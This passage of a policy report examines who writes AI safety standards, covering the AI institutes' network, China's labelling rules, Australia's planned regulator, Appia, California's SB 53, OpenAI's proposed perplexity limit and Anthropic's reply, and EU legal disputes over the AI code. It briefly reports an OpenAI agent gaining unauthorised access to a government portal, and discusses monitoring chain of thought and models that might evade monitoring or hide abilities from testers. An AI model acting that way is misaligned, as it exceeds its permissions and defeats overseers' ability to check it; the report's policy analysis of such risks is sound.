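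The members reached agreement through meetings and drafts. In December 2025 CAISI hosted them in San Diego, along with industry and other technical organisations, and the meeting produced a "preliminary consensus", according to NIST (2026). In February the AI Security Institute published the main conclusions of those discussions. NIST had meanwhile released its own draft on automated evaluations, AI 800-2, for public comment. The network finished its document around the time of another meeting in Seoul in July.

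This consensus is looser than ISO's. The institutes describe workshops and exchanges, whereas ISO holds ballots and considers whether there is sustained opposition. Agreement was also easier to reach because no member has to apply the guidance, and because the document covers how to measure a capability but not how much of it is too dangerous. Under the World Trade Organization's principles, the result would not count as an international standard because the ten-member group is not open to every WTO member.

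The United States had a large influence on the text. NIST wrote that the preliminary consensus reflected many of CAISI's efforts, and AISI says that the final guidance builds on AI 800-2 in particular. This may only be because the Americans had done the most work. But in the same statement NIST promised to keep advocating "for U.S. interests" in the network, while under WTO principles international standards should give no country privileges. The quality of a measurement method doesn't depend on who proposes it, so this conflict matters little for scoring rules. It would matter much more if the network began to recommend which models are safe enough to release.

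### China's labelling standard

In China the state can make a technical committee's standards mandatory. The cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, includes officials, researchers and companies. Chinese national standards are either recommended or mandatory, and TC260 has written both kinds for AI. Its mandatory standard on labelling AI-generated content, GB 45438-2025, took effect on 1 September 2025, less than a year after a draft went out for public comment.

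The standard sets the minimum height of letters in an image's visible label at 5 per cent of the length of the image's shortest side. A label at the start of a video must stay on screen for at least two seconds. Services must also put a hidden label with information about the provider in the file's data. A separate regulation from the internet regulator and three other authorities requires AI services to apply the labels and online platforms to check for them.

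The European Union's marking code covers the same subject, but companies may decline to sign it. China's rules are mandatory and make clear what companies must do, and a platform can write software that looks for the same hidden label in every file.

China's example also shows that the argument from elections applies only to some governments, since Chinese citizens cannot vote out theirs. Under the labelling regulation, a service may give a user content without a visible label, but it must keep records of doing so for at least six months. Those records could help the police find a fraudster, or the author of a satirical video about an official. The requirement is technically clear and legally binding, but that is not enough to make it legitimate.

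### Australia's plan for a law and a regulator

Australia intends to put binding duties on developers through its parliament. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to a government portal for health statistics. The government ordered a rapid review, accepted all 18 of its recommendations, and announced mandatory standards for frontier developers on 10 November, according to Mills (2026), in *AI Safety Obligations Mandated for Frontier Developers*. Under the plan, developers of the most sophisticated models would have to:

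- keep their models secure, both while building them and once they are in use;
- look for serious risks and deal with them;
- let independent evaluators test their models;
- report significant incidents to the government quickly;
- make their safety and security frameworks public;
- revise their practices as standards develop.

A new AI safety regulator would enforce these duties and could impose penalties. The government expects to legislate in early 2027, but at the time of the announcement it had not published a bill, set the size of the penalties or decided exactly which developers the law would cover.

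Until now Australia has relied on advice. In October 2025 its National AI Centre reduced an earlier voluntary safety standard to six recommended practices. Several of these, including those on testing and risk management, resemble the planned duties, so those duties will be familiar to a company that followed the advice. The plan would also add a regulator and a penalty.

The last duty on the list would require developers to keep up with standards as they evolve, so whoever writes those standards would in effect be changing Australian law. That could be the regulator's own staff, the international network, ISO, or the companies themselves, and the choice would determine how far the detailed rules rest on parliament's authority.

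### From advice to binding rule

The same government can work at several points on the scale at once, as the United States does.

| Document | Position on the scale | What a company risks by ignoring it |
|---|---|---|
| The network's guidance and the AI Security Institute's statement | Advice | No penalty from the institutes |
| NIST's zero drafts | Proposals to standards bodies | Nothing, unless a standard follows and a law or contract refers to it |
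| NIST's risk management framework | Advice that other laws can use | The loss of a legal defence in some places, such as Texas |
| The White House Accord | A public promise with dates | Embarrassment, but no stated penalty |
| The US access framework | Voluntary on paper | Possible use of other government powers, such as export controls |
| Australia's planned duties | Binding once legislated | Penalties that the government has not yet specified |
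| China's labelling standard | Binding since September 2025 | Action by the authorities |

Making a rule binding does not automatically make it more legitimate. People have little reason to object to the authority behind advice, since they can disregard it. The more pressure a standard puts on people to comply, the more it needs a clear mandate and published criteria. The American access framework has the weakest claim to legitimacy on the list because it combines strong pressure with unpublished rules.

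### Dependence on the companies

AISI has no legal power to make a company share a model. It relies on developers' goodwill, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that this arrangement has come under threat. A company can stop cooperating, or give testers less time and fewer details than they need.

An institute's dependence on AI companies could affect its guidance as well as its tests. An institute that hopes to get access to a company's next model has a reason to be careful about recommending something expensive. AISI's promise not to mandate requirements accurately describes its powers, but an institute that needed to avoid offending the companies would probably make the same promise.

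Companies also benefit from cooperating. Government specialists look for dangerous flaws in their products, sometimes using classified information that no private tester has, and developers can tell customers that they cooperate. These benefits probably keep the arrangement going in ordinary times. They are less reassuring when a test shows that a company should delay a product worth billions, because the company's interests and the public's are then furthest apart.

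### Guidance that changes with the government

Governments can also change their institutes' priorities quickly. When Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, it said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. In July 2025 the Trump administration told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its risk management framework. CDO Magazine reported that CAISI had renegotiated earlier agreements with developers to fit the commerce secretary's directives.

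By March 2026, the centre's areas of focus included supporting the adoption of AI throughout the American economy and shaping the international environment in favour of American AI, according to NIST (2026). A body with those aims may still run excellent tests, but foreign buyers have some reason to wonder whether its guidance puts safety first.

Supporters can answer that this is accountability, since voters chose a government with different views and its agencies followed. An institute that ignored the election would be harder to defend. This argument is convincing for political priorities, such as whether to study bias, but not for measurements. An election does not change how many hacking tasks a model can complete, and companies that design their testing around a method need it to last longer than a term of office.

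Some of the work has lasted. NIST published its risk management framework under President Biden, and the agency's web page *Super intelligence* (2017), last updated on 30 September 2026, still lists it. The move towards measurement in the institutes' network may also help the work last, because governments that disagree about regulation can agree on how to run a test. The zero drafts offer more protection, since a new president cannot rewrite a standard that a private organisation has already published.

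### Microsoft's case for mandatory testing

Microsoft, which develops AI models but is not among the Accord's six signatories, wants legislation to address the dependence on goodwill. Its *AI Safety Can't Wait* (December 2026) argues that governments should have to test the models at the "true frontier" before release, and that "it is time to make that testing mandatory under the rule of law".

Microsoft reasons that scrutiny should increase with risk. For most models, a developer's own tests and independent assessors may be enough. A model that goes beyond all earlier ones may have abilities nobody has studied, and Microsoft thinks government expertise and sensitive data are especially valuable for such models. It wants governments to set safety and robustness standards that build on existing industry practices, and to keep authority over the requirements and the important decisions. It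 also wants countries to accept one another's assessments where their methods are equivalent, so that companies need not repeat the same test in every market.

Microsoft has a commercial interest in the details of its proposal. A duty limited to models that define the frontier would exempt most of the industry and might fall mainly on Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Mutual recognition would save any large exporter money. Neither point refutes the argument. The best reason for a legal duty is that it would fix the main weakness of voluntary testing, which lets a company withhold a model because it fears the result. A statute would also be harder for a new government to change than a guidance document.

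But even with a legal right of access, testers would still need good tests, and *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap* finds growing agreement among experts and governments that current evaluations fall short. Testers also need the developer's help to get the best performance out of an unfamiliar model, so they would still depend partly on the company even under a law. And if a developer must pass a test, somebody has to set the pass mark, which the institutes have so far avoided doing.

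Microsoft's proposal would reach most of the leading developers only if American legislators acted. Duball reports that Trump continues to oppose federal AI legislation and that Congress is at an impasse.

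## The case for standards written by developers and industry consortia

AI companies can write safety rules without waiting for a deadlocked Congress. They set rules for their own laboratories, draft specifications together in industry groups, and have recently begun to argue in public about shared limits on their models. They are unelected and sell the products the rules cover, but their supporters reply that developers know the most about the risks and can act soonest.

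### What developers know first

A developer can notice dangerous behaviour while a model is still in training, when outside testers may not know the model exists. It can also change its practice at once, without waiting for a committee to agree on definitions. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) described two safeguards that OpenAI had introduced for its Astra model. OpenAI monitors everything the model does during a task, including its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. It also requires an alignment evaluation before more of its staff can use the model.

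Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, wants to turn such practices into industry standards, starting with monitoring, "with or without government support". He also wants a duty to warn. If a model breaks through another organisation's security during development or testing and gets into its protected systems, the developer would have to tell that organisation promptly in writing.

He presents these standards as an addition to mandatory federal rules, and concedes that frontier laboratories today "largely set their own rules". OpenAI is therefore arguing for standards to use until federal rules exist. That could take years, because a voluntary scheme that seems to work gives legislators a reason to put off a law.

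OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* compares shared standards among the laboratories to building codes and fire standards, which have saved many lives. The comparison gives only limited support to standards written by developers. The National Board of Fire Underwriters, an association of fire insurers, published an influential American model building code in 1905. Insurers had to pay when buildings burned down, so they had good reason to make the code strict. An AI developer may have less reason to be strict, because it may bear only a small part of the damage if its model helps somebody attack a hospital's computers.

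### Appia's specifications

On 17 June 2026 the Linux Foundation (2026), a non-profit organisation that hosts open-source software projects, announced a new consortium, the Appia Foundation. Appia will write specifications for checking whether AI models and products meet existing standards and legal frameworks. An international standard may require a company to manage a risk without specifying what evidence an assessor should ask for. Appia plans to publish testing criteria, evaluation guidelines and a classification of the parts of an AI system.

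The specifications will come in modules, so that each company has an assessor check only the parts relevant to its own role. For example, a developer might sell a language model to a software firm that uses it to build a loan-screening tool for a bank. The developer would show that its model meets the relevant modules, such as those on security. The software firm could reuse that evidence and have an assessor check only what it had added. The bank would receive both sets of evidence and check how its own staff use the tool. The Linux Foundation calls this "evidence pass-through".

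Shared testing could save a lot of time. If 200 firms build on the same model and each spends ten days testing it, the total is 2,000 days. If the developer has the model tested once, also over ten days, and each firm needs one day to confirm that the results apply to its product, the total is 210 days. But a mistake in the shared test would then affect 200 products. A firm that retrains the model on its own data may also change the behaviour that the developer tested. Appia's specifications will have to state which changes invalidate earlier evidence, and a firm that wants to avoid paying for a new test will prefer that they list few such changes.

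Appia's thirteen initial members come from several kinds of business:

| Main business, for this purpose | Members |
|---|---|
| Frontier AI models | Google, Microsoft, OpenAI |
| Chips, telecommunications and industrial equipment | Arm, Ericsson, Mitsubishi Electric, Omron, Schneider Electric, Siemens |
| Payments | Mastercard |
| AI testing, compliance and insurance | Armilla AI, Naaia, Nemko |

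Most of Appia's members will use or assess AI models rather than build the most capable ones, which is an advantage. Siemens puts AI into factories and railways, so it has reason to want tests that find faulty models before its customers do. Armilla AI hopes shared criteria will let insurers price AI risk, so at least one member has some of the fire insurers' motives. But the testing and compliance firms earn more if every product needs a certificate.

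Appia operates under the Joint Development Foundation, a branch of the Linux Foundation that provides legal structure and staff to groups writing specifications. The Linux Foundation promised a "neutrally governed environment" and invited others to join, but it announced Appia without saying who votes, how large a majority a specification needs, or whether a higher fee buys more influence.

Those details could decide who controls the text. With one vote for each initial member, the three frontier developers would hold 23 per cent of the votes. They could not pass anything alone, and even under ISO's rule that more than a quarter of the votes can block a draft, they would need one ally to block it. But some Linux Foundation projects guarantee a governing board seat to each member that pays the top fee, while ordinary members share a few seats. If Appia did the same, a few rich companies could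 outvote everyone else, and it would be neutral only in the sense that no single company was in charge.

JDF can also bring a finished specification into the consensus system by submitting it to ISO and IEC for a vote by national bodies. It did this with SPDX, a format for listing the components of a piece of software, which became an international standard in 2021. National bodies would vote on an Appia specification only after Appia's members had settled the main choices, but they could still reject it.

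The Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, has a much narrower membership, limited to companies that develop frontier models. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. The Forum publishes papers on topics such as how to write a safety framework, and its members have agreed to share information about threats and vulnerabilities. A small group of developers can discuss a newly discovered weakness more freely than a consortium that includes their customers. But the narrow membership also makes the Forum a poor place to decide how safe a model has to be, because a stricter standard would raise every member's costs.

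### California turns a company's promises into duties

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, uses developers' knowledge without relying entirely on their good intentions. The law, which the governor signed in September 2025, requires large frontier developers to write, publish and follow a safety framework. Each company chooses its own tests and thresholds, but its framework has to explain how it tests for catastrophic risks, how it decides whether its safeguards are adequate, and how it takes account of national and international standards and industry best practice.

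The state can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million if a company breaks its own framework. The maximum is 0.2 per cent of $500 million, the annual revenue threshold for a large frontier developer. A company may change its framework, but it must publish the new text and its reasons within 30 days of a material change. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services.

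*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report led by Scott Singer, explains the reasoning behind SB 53. AI changes so quickly that legislators risk locking in a bad rule if they act early and leaving people exposed to serious harm if they wait. SB 53 addresses this dilemma by producing evidence for later laws. It lets companies design their own risk management, because they hold much of the expertise, but requires them to disclose the evidence behind it so that public bodies can check their claims.

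A good reason to let companies write the first version of a standard is that regulators can then compare different methods before requiring one. For example, five companies might each publish a method for testing whether a model can help with a cyberattack.

The checking is much less developed than the trusting. According to Ziosi and the other authors, California still has to:

- strengthen its capacity to evaluate models and assess the companies' claims;
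- make sure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents;
- prepare for AI that fully automates AI research, which could make progress suddenly much faster.

The state must also decide which companies the law should cover, how detailed a framework must be, and how to sort incident reports so that officials notice the important ones.

Whether the law works could depend on how detailed companies' promises are. One company might promise to run 50 hacking tests before each release and publish an outside evaluator's findings, while another promises only "appropriate testing". A court could easily tell whether the first company had kept its promise, but would struggle to tell whether the second had. The more careful company therefore takes the greater legal risk, and its lawyers will advise it to promise less next year. Requiring a minimum level of detail would remove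 much of this incentive, although California would then be writing part of the framework itself.

OpenAI supports SB 53 and similar measures in New York and Illinois. Its *Public policy agenda* describes these measures as emphasizing public reporting, whistleblower protection and "enforceable accountability". Lehane also announced OpenAI's support for two California bills that would address part of the first gap. One would set up a process to designate qualified independent assessors, and the other would require AI auditors to register and meet standards of independence.

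People with this expertise move easily between the two sides. One of the Carnegie report's authors now works at Anthropic and one of its advisers at OpenAI, while another author has joined the state office that receives the incident reports. All three finished their work on the report before they moved, so the moves are no reason to dismiss it, but they show how few people California can choose from to check the companies.

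### OpenAI proposes a common limit

SB 53 leaves each company to decide when a model is too dangerous to develop further. In November 2026 OpenAI proposed that the laboratories make part of that decision together. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for "common limits" that developers would promise not to cross until they could understand and monitor their models better. One possible condition for crossing them is a successor to today's method of reading a model's chain of thought.

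Developers need a common measure to apply a shared limit, and Pachocki suggested starting with perplexity. Developers first train a language model to predict the next piece of a text, and perplexity measures how well it does this. If the model gives a probability of one in four to each piece that actually follows, its perplexity is 4, as though it were choosing among four equally likely options. Lower perplexity means better predictions. Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, called the pretraining loss.

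OpenAI published its own models' scores for the first time. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that they fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to under 0.8 for the newest models. Pachocki, the chief scientist, expects further "transformative capabilities" at scores of about 0.68 to 0.7, but does not know what they will be. Before anyone first uses such models, he wants developers to agree on how to evaluate them and how to attack one another's safety arguments.

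The proposal is attractive because perplexity gives one number for general progress, whereas tests of specific abilities, such as hacking, may miss abilities that nobody thought to test. Perplexity also works better than a limit on computing power if developers keep finding ways to train stronger models with the same amount of it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, calls perplexity a good candidate for one measure among several and thanks OpenAI for publishing figures that help its competitors.

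Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, soon pointed out a problem with measuring loss per token. Models read text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and Anthropic's models divide a text into more tokens than OpenAI's do. Two models could predict the same page equally well, each with a total loss of 1,000. If one divides the page into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,250, their losses per token are 1.0 and 0.8, so the second looks much closer to the limit.

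OpenAI staff answered that this was not yet a specific proposal and that the adjustment was easy. They were right that it is easy, since one can divide by the number of characters instead. Davidmanheim's complaint was about fairness. On this view, a company acting in good faith should not leave its rivals to explain why its rule needs correcting. A standards committee that included Anthropic's engineers would probably have caught the problem before anybody published a draft.

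On 30 November OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, gave the idea the company's official backing in *People must remain in control of the future*. They argued for limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people, and said these limits could loosen as safety methods improve. A developer would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. They said that OpenAI's September pause in training its most capable models had come "at a real competitive cost", and that shared rules would keep cautious laboratories from falling behind.

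Competition is the best reason for a joint standard. A company that stops alone may lose customers and researchers to a competitor that continues, and the competitor may build the dangerous model anyway. If all the leading companies stop at the same point, none falls behind the others. But each must believe that the others have stopped. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that OpenAI did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rule.

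Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, a commentary on the statement, calls it a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. This is a fair description of the present position, but it goes too far as a criticism of the idea, because a limit that can be raised next year still applies today. Competition law is another obstacle, since authorities are suspicious when rivals agree to hold back their products, even for a good reason.

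### Anthropic's reply

*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), Anthropic's reply to Pachocki's essay, appeared on 4 December, twelve days after the essay and well within the time ISO allows for comments on a draft. Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, welcomed the disclosure, published Anthropic's loss figures in return, and gave three reasons why loss alone would make a bad limit.

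It ignores the second stage of training. After a model has learned to predict text, developers use reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers, to teach it to solve problems and write code. Pretraining loss does not change during this stage, but the model's abilities can improve a great deal. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives Kaplan's comparisons of four OpenAI models:

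| Models | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's score for overall capability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o1 | Almost the same | 127 and 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 and o3 | Lower for GPT-4.5 | 137 and 149 |

A limit based on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. This is strong evidence against using loss alone, though the capability scores come from Anthropic's own scale.

Kaplan also thinks the measure is easy to cheat. A company could adjust its training to make the loss look worse without making the model less capable. Zach Stein-Perlman made the same objection in a comment on Davidmanheim's post. Davidmanheim replied that most other plausible measures would be even easier to manipulate, but agreed that a limit on pretraining alone was not enough.

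The third problem is that a badly chosen safety limit could push companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that depart from human intentions. Anthropic uses thousands of training environments for reinforcement learning, and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

Kaplan would keep loss as one measure and add three others: the finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. These are closer to what people fear, but harder to measure. A model that can evade monitoring might also hide that ability from its testers, and outsiders can't easily check the speed of a company's internal research.

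Even with two sets of loss figures published, readers cannot tell which laboratory is ahead. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports Kaplan's warning that each laboratory measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so readers can compare the shapes of the curves but not their heights. A common limit would require a shared test text that none of the companies had trained on, and someone would have to keep it secret from them.

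### The Dumfries House Principles

On the same day as Kaplan's reply, the Ditchley Foundation, a private organisation that holds discussions on international affairs, published a set of principles that nearly all the leading companies could support. In September King Charles had brought AI leaders together at Dumfries House in Scotland to consider whether they could agree on shared principles, and the foundation then developed the text in confidential talks. The foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) lists Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon among the contributors, along with people from government, universities, civil society and philanthropy.

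A foundation that sells no AI has an advantage over a consortium in drafting standards, because no company has to accept a rival's wording. The confidential talks may also have let executives admit doubts they would not express in public. But outsiders cannot tell which proposals the companies resisted, or whether the charities changed any of the text.

*King Charles's AI summit produces 10 principles for human-centred AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports ten principles, including that AI should be "safe, honest and transparent by design", that humans must remain accountable where the stakes are highest, and that caution at the frontier is common sense. An engineer could not test a model against any of these. For example, a company that had paused its training and one that had refused to pause could both endorse caution.

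Ditchley offers the principles as values and limits against which people can judge their choices, and says they are not meant to prescribe a system of regulation. Sir John Lazar, president of the Royal Academy of Engineering, welcomed them and said engineers now had to put them into practice, including by being clear about who is accountable at each stage of a system's life. Turning principles into practice is the purpose of a standard, and agreement would become difficult at that stage.

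### Do companies write rules they already meet?

Critics of industry standards object that companies will write down what they already do, call it a standard, and leave their rivals and the public to live with it.

Under SB 53, as under the White House Accord, a company that writes its own rules can describe what it already does and comply from the first day. The law mainly prevents a company from secretly dropping a safeguard it has promised. That has some value when competition is fierce, but a legislator who wanted safer models than companies now build would have to require them.

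Appia may also start from what its members do now. At its launch, Ann O'Leary, OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, said it could help turn "emerging frontier AI practices" into open specifications. Large developers would easily meet a specification based on their own practices, while a smaller competitor with a different but equally safe method might have to rebuild its tests. The customers among Appia's members provide some protection against tests that are too easy, because they would suffer if a certified model failed.

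These standards offer less protection to people who never chose the product. A bank wants a lending tool to predict who will repay, but it may lose little if the tool wrongly refuses a few hundred creditworthy people. Appia's executive director, Craig Shank, said when the Linux Foundation announced the consortium that people whose loans, schools and jobs depend on AI deserve systems that meet sound criteria. None of the consortium's thirteen initial members is a consumer group, a trade union or a civil-rights organisation.

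Joining might not help such groups much anyway. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* names nine standards bodies and industry groups that the company takes part in, including Appia, the Frontier Model Forum and the AI committee of ISO and IEC. A charity with one technical employee would struggle to follow even two of them. The same statement describes OpenAI's playbook on what outside evaluators should disclose about their tests. The advice is sensible and close to the AI institutes' own guidance, but it comes from a company that the evaluators will examine.

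The objection applies less well to the proposal on perplexity. OpenAI's published scores had not reached the range that worried Pachocki, so a limit there would not affect its existing models but would constrain its next ones. As one of the leading developers, OpenAI would probably reach the limit before most of its competitors and have to wait while they caught up. A company that only wanted to describe its current practice would not propose this. However, nobody has specified a number for the limit, so the sacrifice is still hypothetical.

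Rivals could also take part. Anthropic exposed the weaknesses in OpenAI's measure without a seat on a committee, and it had a commercial reason to look for them. Davidmanheim and Stein-Perlman, who also had no seat, found problems using only the published essay. Public argument gave OpenAI much of the informed criticism that defenders of consensus expect from a committee. But critics had no right to an answer, and OpenAI could ignore one who lacked Anthropic's data and reputation more easily than it could ignore Kaplan.

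Some of these weaknesses are easy to fix. Appia could publish its voting rules before its first specification, limit the votes of any one industry, and pay for a few seats for representatives of the people affected. If the developers agree on a capability limit, an AI institute could hold the secret test text and run each company's model on it. The companies would then no longer measure their own models, although they would still choose the score at which they had to stop.

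## Who has authority to set the rules, and who can review them

A developer can publish limits for its own models without anyone's permission. Authority becomes an issue when a regulator or judge uses a document to assess companies that did not write it. Lawyers then ask whether the drafters stayed within the power that legislators gave them, and who can correct the document if they did not. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models faced detailed criticism on these grounds before its chairs had finished it.

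### Ebers's argument against the code

In Verfassungsblog's *When Guidance Becomes Overreach* (2025), which appeared four weeks after the third draft, the legal scholar Martin Ebers argued that the code was about to take the Commission beyond its powers. His argument runs as follows:

1. The code will shape how the Commission enforces the AI Act, even though companies may prove compliance in other ways. The EU's Court of Justice treats harmonised standards as part of EU law, and it will treat the code the same way. The drafting and the content must therefore both respect the rule of law.
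2. A regulation governs how standards bodies write harmonised standards. Nothing similar governs the code, because Article 56 of the Act only authorises the AI Office, in vague terms, to invite people to take part.
3. The code needs the Commission's approval through an implementing act, a measure that puts a law into practice. Under the EU treaties, an implementing act may not amend the law or add to it.
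4. The third draft added to the law. For example, it required companies to obtain an outside assessment of systemic risks before release.

Ebers concluded that the Commission could not lawfully approve the draft as it stood. He objected that the Parliament and the Council had never agreed to the new duties, which made the code a "Trojan horse" for reshaping the Act. He did not argue that the duties were unreasonable.

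### Whether the code is part of EU law

The ruling behind Ebers's first step came from a dispute over a youth centre in Dublin. James Elliott Construction had built the centre on crushed rock from Irish Asphalt. The rock contained pyrite, a mineral that can swell, and the floors and walls cracked. The builder sued the supplier, and Ireland's Supreme Court asked the Court of Justice whether it had jurisdiction to interpret the European standard for such rock.

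In 2016 the Court of Justice ruled that it could interpret a harmonised standard, because such a standard forms part of EU law. A private organisation had written the standard, but the Commission had requested it, monitored the work and published the reference in the *Official Journal*, which gave the standard its legal effect. The Court added that Irish judges were not bound by the standard in how they decided whether the rock met the contract.

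The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI resembles a harmonised standard in that legislators provided for it, the AI Office organised its drafting, and the Commission assessed the result, but it lacks the same legal effect. Articles 53 and 55 of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, reserve the presumption of conformity for harmonised standards, although Ebers wrote that compliance with the code would bring it. As MediaLaws points out, the code does not even bind the Commission when it interprets the Act.

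Ebers was right about enforcement, however. Under the Act, the Commission must consider a company's commitments under a code when it sets a fine. In its July 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models, the Commission said that it would focus on whether signatories keep those commitments, and that companies outside the code might face more requests for information.

These are strong reasons to follow the code, but they are practical ones. The Court could extend *James Elliott* to a document with this much influence, or it could limit the ruling to documents that carry a presumption of conformity, so Ebers is too confident in saying there is "little doubt" about the outcome.

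### The missing procedure

No regulation sets out how to draft a code. The 2012 standardisation regulation requires standards bodies to publish their work programmes and encourage small firms and civil society to take part, and it lets national governments formally object to a standard. Article 56 of the AI Act contains no such safeguards for codes.

The code's process was more open than Ebers said. He described it as having no transparency and no oversight from member states, but anyone could read each draft, the chairs presented their work to the AI Board and to a working group of the European Parliament, and the Board later assessed the final text.

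The standards bodies are also less open than he implied, because the 2012 regulation does not give the public access to their minutes or working drafts. The EU's law on access to documents covers the AI Office's files on the code, because the Office is part of the Commission, but it does not cover CEN and CENELEC, which are private organisations. A journalist may therefore have a better legal chance of finding out how a clause came about if it is in the code than if it is in a harmonised standard.

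### What the Commission approved

On 1 August 2025 the Commission issued an opinion that the code was adequate. Under Article 56 as it then stood, the Commission could also have approved the code through an implementing act, which would have given it "general validity" in the EU, but it did not have to. Companies could sign the code and rely on it without such an act, although Ebers had assumed that the code would take effect only with one.

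Implementing acts can fill in a law's details but cannot add to the law. In a 2014 case about EURES, the EU's job-search network, the Court of Justice allowed the Commission to spell out a law's content as long as the detail served the law's general aims and was necessary or appropriate for carrying it out. The three duties that Ebers singled out show how hard it can be to tell detail from addition.

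| Duty in the third draft | Ebers's objection | What happened in the final code |
|---|---|---|
| Obtain an outside assessment of systemic risks before release | The Act requires evaluation and adversarial testing, but not by outsiders | Kept, with exceptions for models about as safe as one already assessed and for companies that can find no suitable evaluator |
| Try to find out whether the crawler that collected protected content obeyed robots.txt, the file in which a website tells crawlers what to leave alone | The Act contains no such duty | Dropped |
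| Reduce the risk that products built on the model repeatedly generate content that infringes copyright, and forbid such uses | EU copyright law does not make the model's provider answer for other companies' products | Kept in a revised form, with safeguards in the model and a ban in its terms of use |

The outside assessment requirement is the hardest to classify. Article 55 requires companies to evaluate their models with state-of-the-art methods, and a recital, an explanatory paragraph at the start of the Act, mentions independent external testing as one option. A defender of the code can argue that an evaluation is not state of the art if the company is the only judge of its own dangerous product. Ebers can answer that a recital cannot create a duty, and that by mentioning external testing as an option, legislators chose not to require it. The exceptions in the code's final text help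 the defender, but a company that qualifies for neither still has to bring in outsiders.

Suppose a signatory relies only on its own staff for an evaluation, and the Commission wants to fine it. The Commission can fine a company for breaking the Act, so it would have to show that the evaluation fell short of Article 55. The lack of outside evaluators would only be evidence of that. The company could then ask the EU courts to review the fine, which they may cancel, reduce or increase. During that review, the company could challenge a measure that goes beyond the Act, even though it had signed up to it.

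The code is harder to challenge before anybody has been fined, because the treaties do not let companies ask the EU courts to annul a mere opinion. French banks challenged guidelines from the European Banking Authority indirectly, through a national court. The Court of Justice ruled in 2021 that the banks could not have the guidelines annulled, since they were not binding, but it examined whether the Authority had stayed within its powers because the French court had asked it to. A judge hearing a copyright dispute could perhaps refer a question about the AI code in the same way. This is less likely for the safety chapter, because the Commission alone enforces those duties and few cases will start in national courts.

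An implementing act would have exposed the code to Ebers's constitutional objection, but it would also have required a vote by member-state representatives and allowed a more direct challenge in court. By issuing an opinion instead, the Commission avoided both the objection and much of the scrutiny. That lack of scrutiny is a better criticism of the code than the claim that it broke the treaties.

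The 2026 amendment to the Act went further in the same direction by having the Commission alone judge the code, though it consults the AI Board. Ebers had urged both bodies to examine the code critically.

### When an authority gives its power away

The EU's courts also limit how far a public authority can delegate its decisions. In the leading case, the High Authority of the European Coal and Steel Community, a forerunner of the Commission, had let private bodies run a scheme that charged steelmakers a levy to hold down the price of imported scrap metal. Meroni, an Italian steel company, challenged the demand for its share, and the Court annulled the demand in 1958.

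The Court held that an authority may delegate clearly defined executive tasks if it can supervise them, but not wide discretion to make policy, because that would also hand over its responsibility. The Court relaxed this rule a little in 2014, when it accepted that the EU's securities regulator could restrict short selling (betting that a share price will fall) in an emergency. Legislators had defined that power closely, and the courts could review its use. The regulator was also a public agency, unlike CEN and CENELEC.

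Words such as "appropriate" in the AI Act raise the concern about delegated power addressed in *Meroni*. A standards committee that decides how many innocent people a face-recognition system may flag can look like a private body making policy. Defenders of the system answer that companies can ignore a standard and that the Commission checks each one before giving it legal effect. The Court did not settle in *James Elliott* how *Meroni* applies to standards, so their argument depends heavily on how thorough the Commission's check is.

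The European Commission told the European Ombudsman that it would use a checklist agreed with CEN-CENELEC for AI Act standards. A standard must be clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices, its tests must be reproducible, and it should avoid interpreting the law. These demands are sensible for most products, but a checklist cannot fix vague wording in the Act itself. The Act calls for "an appropriate level of accuracy", and a committee cannot turn that into a figure without interpreting "appropriate". If the committee leaves the figure out, the standard may leave the choice to each company.

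BEUC's *For a standardisation governance act* (2024), a paper from the European consumer organisation, proposes that the Commission's Regulatory Scrutiny Board check that new product laws do not delegate lawmaking to standards bodies. The Board already reviews the quality of the Commission's legislative proposals, so it could do this before the laws are adopted. The paper also proposes making product laws detailed enough to leave standards bodies little discretion. These changes would help with future laws but come too late for the AI Act unless legislators reopen the relevant articles.

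The problem of delegation mostly disappears if the Commission writes common specifications itself, but Ebers's rule applies in full because common specifications are implementing acts. If the Commission required recruiters to catch at least 60 of every 100 wrongly rejected applications, an employer could argue that the figure adds to the duty of human oversight. The Commission would probably have a good answer, since "effective" oversight has to mean something measurable. Its answer would be much weaker if it banned a type of recruitment software that legislators had chosen to allow.

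### Access to standards and to the work behind them

People can object to a rule only if they can read it. In 2018 the non-profits Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know asked the European Commission for four harmonised standards, most of them on toy safety. The Commission refused in order to protect the standards bodies' copyright and commercial interests. In March 2024 the Court of Justice ruled for the non-profits, holding that there was an overriding public interest in disclosing the standards because they formed part of EU law.

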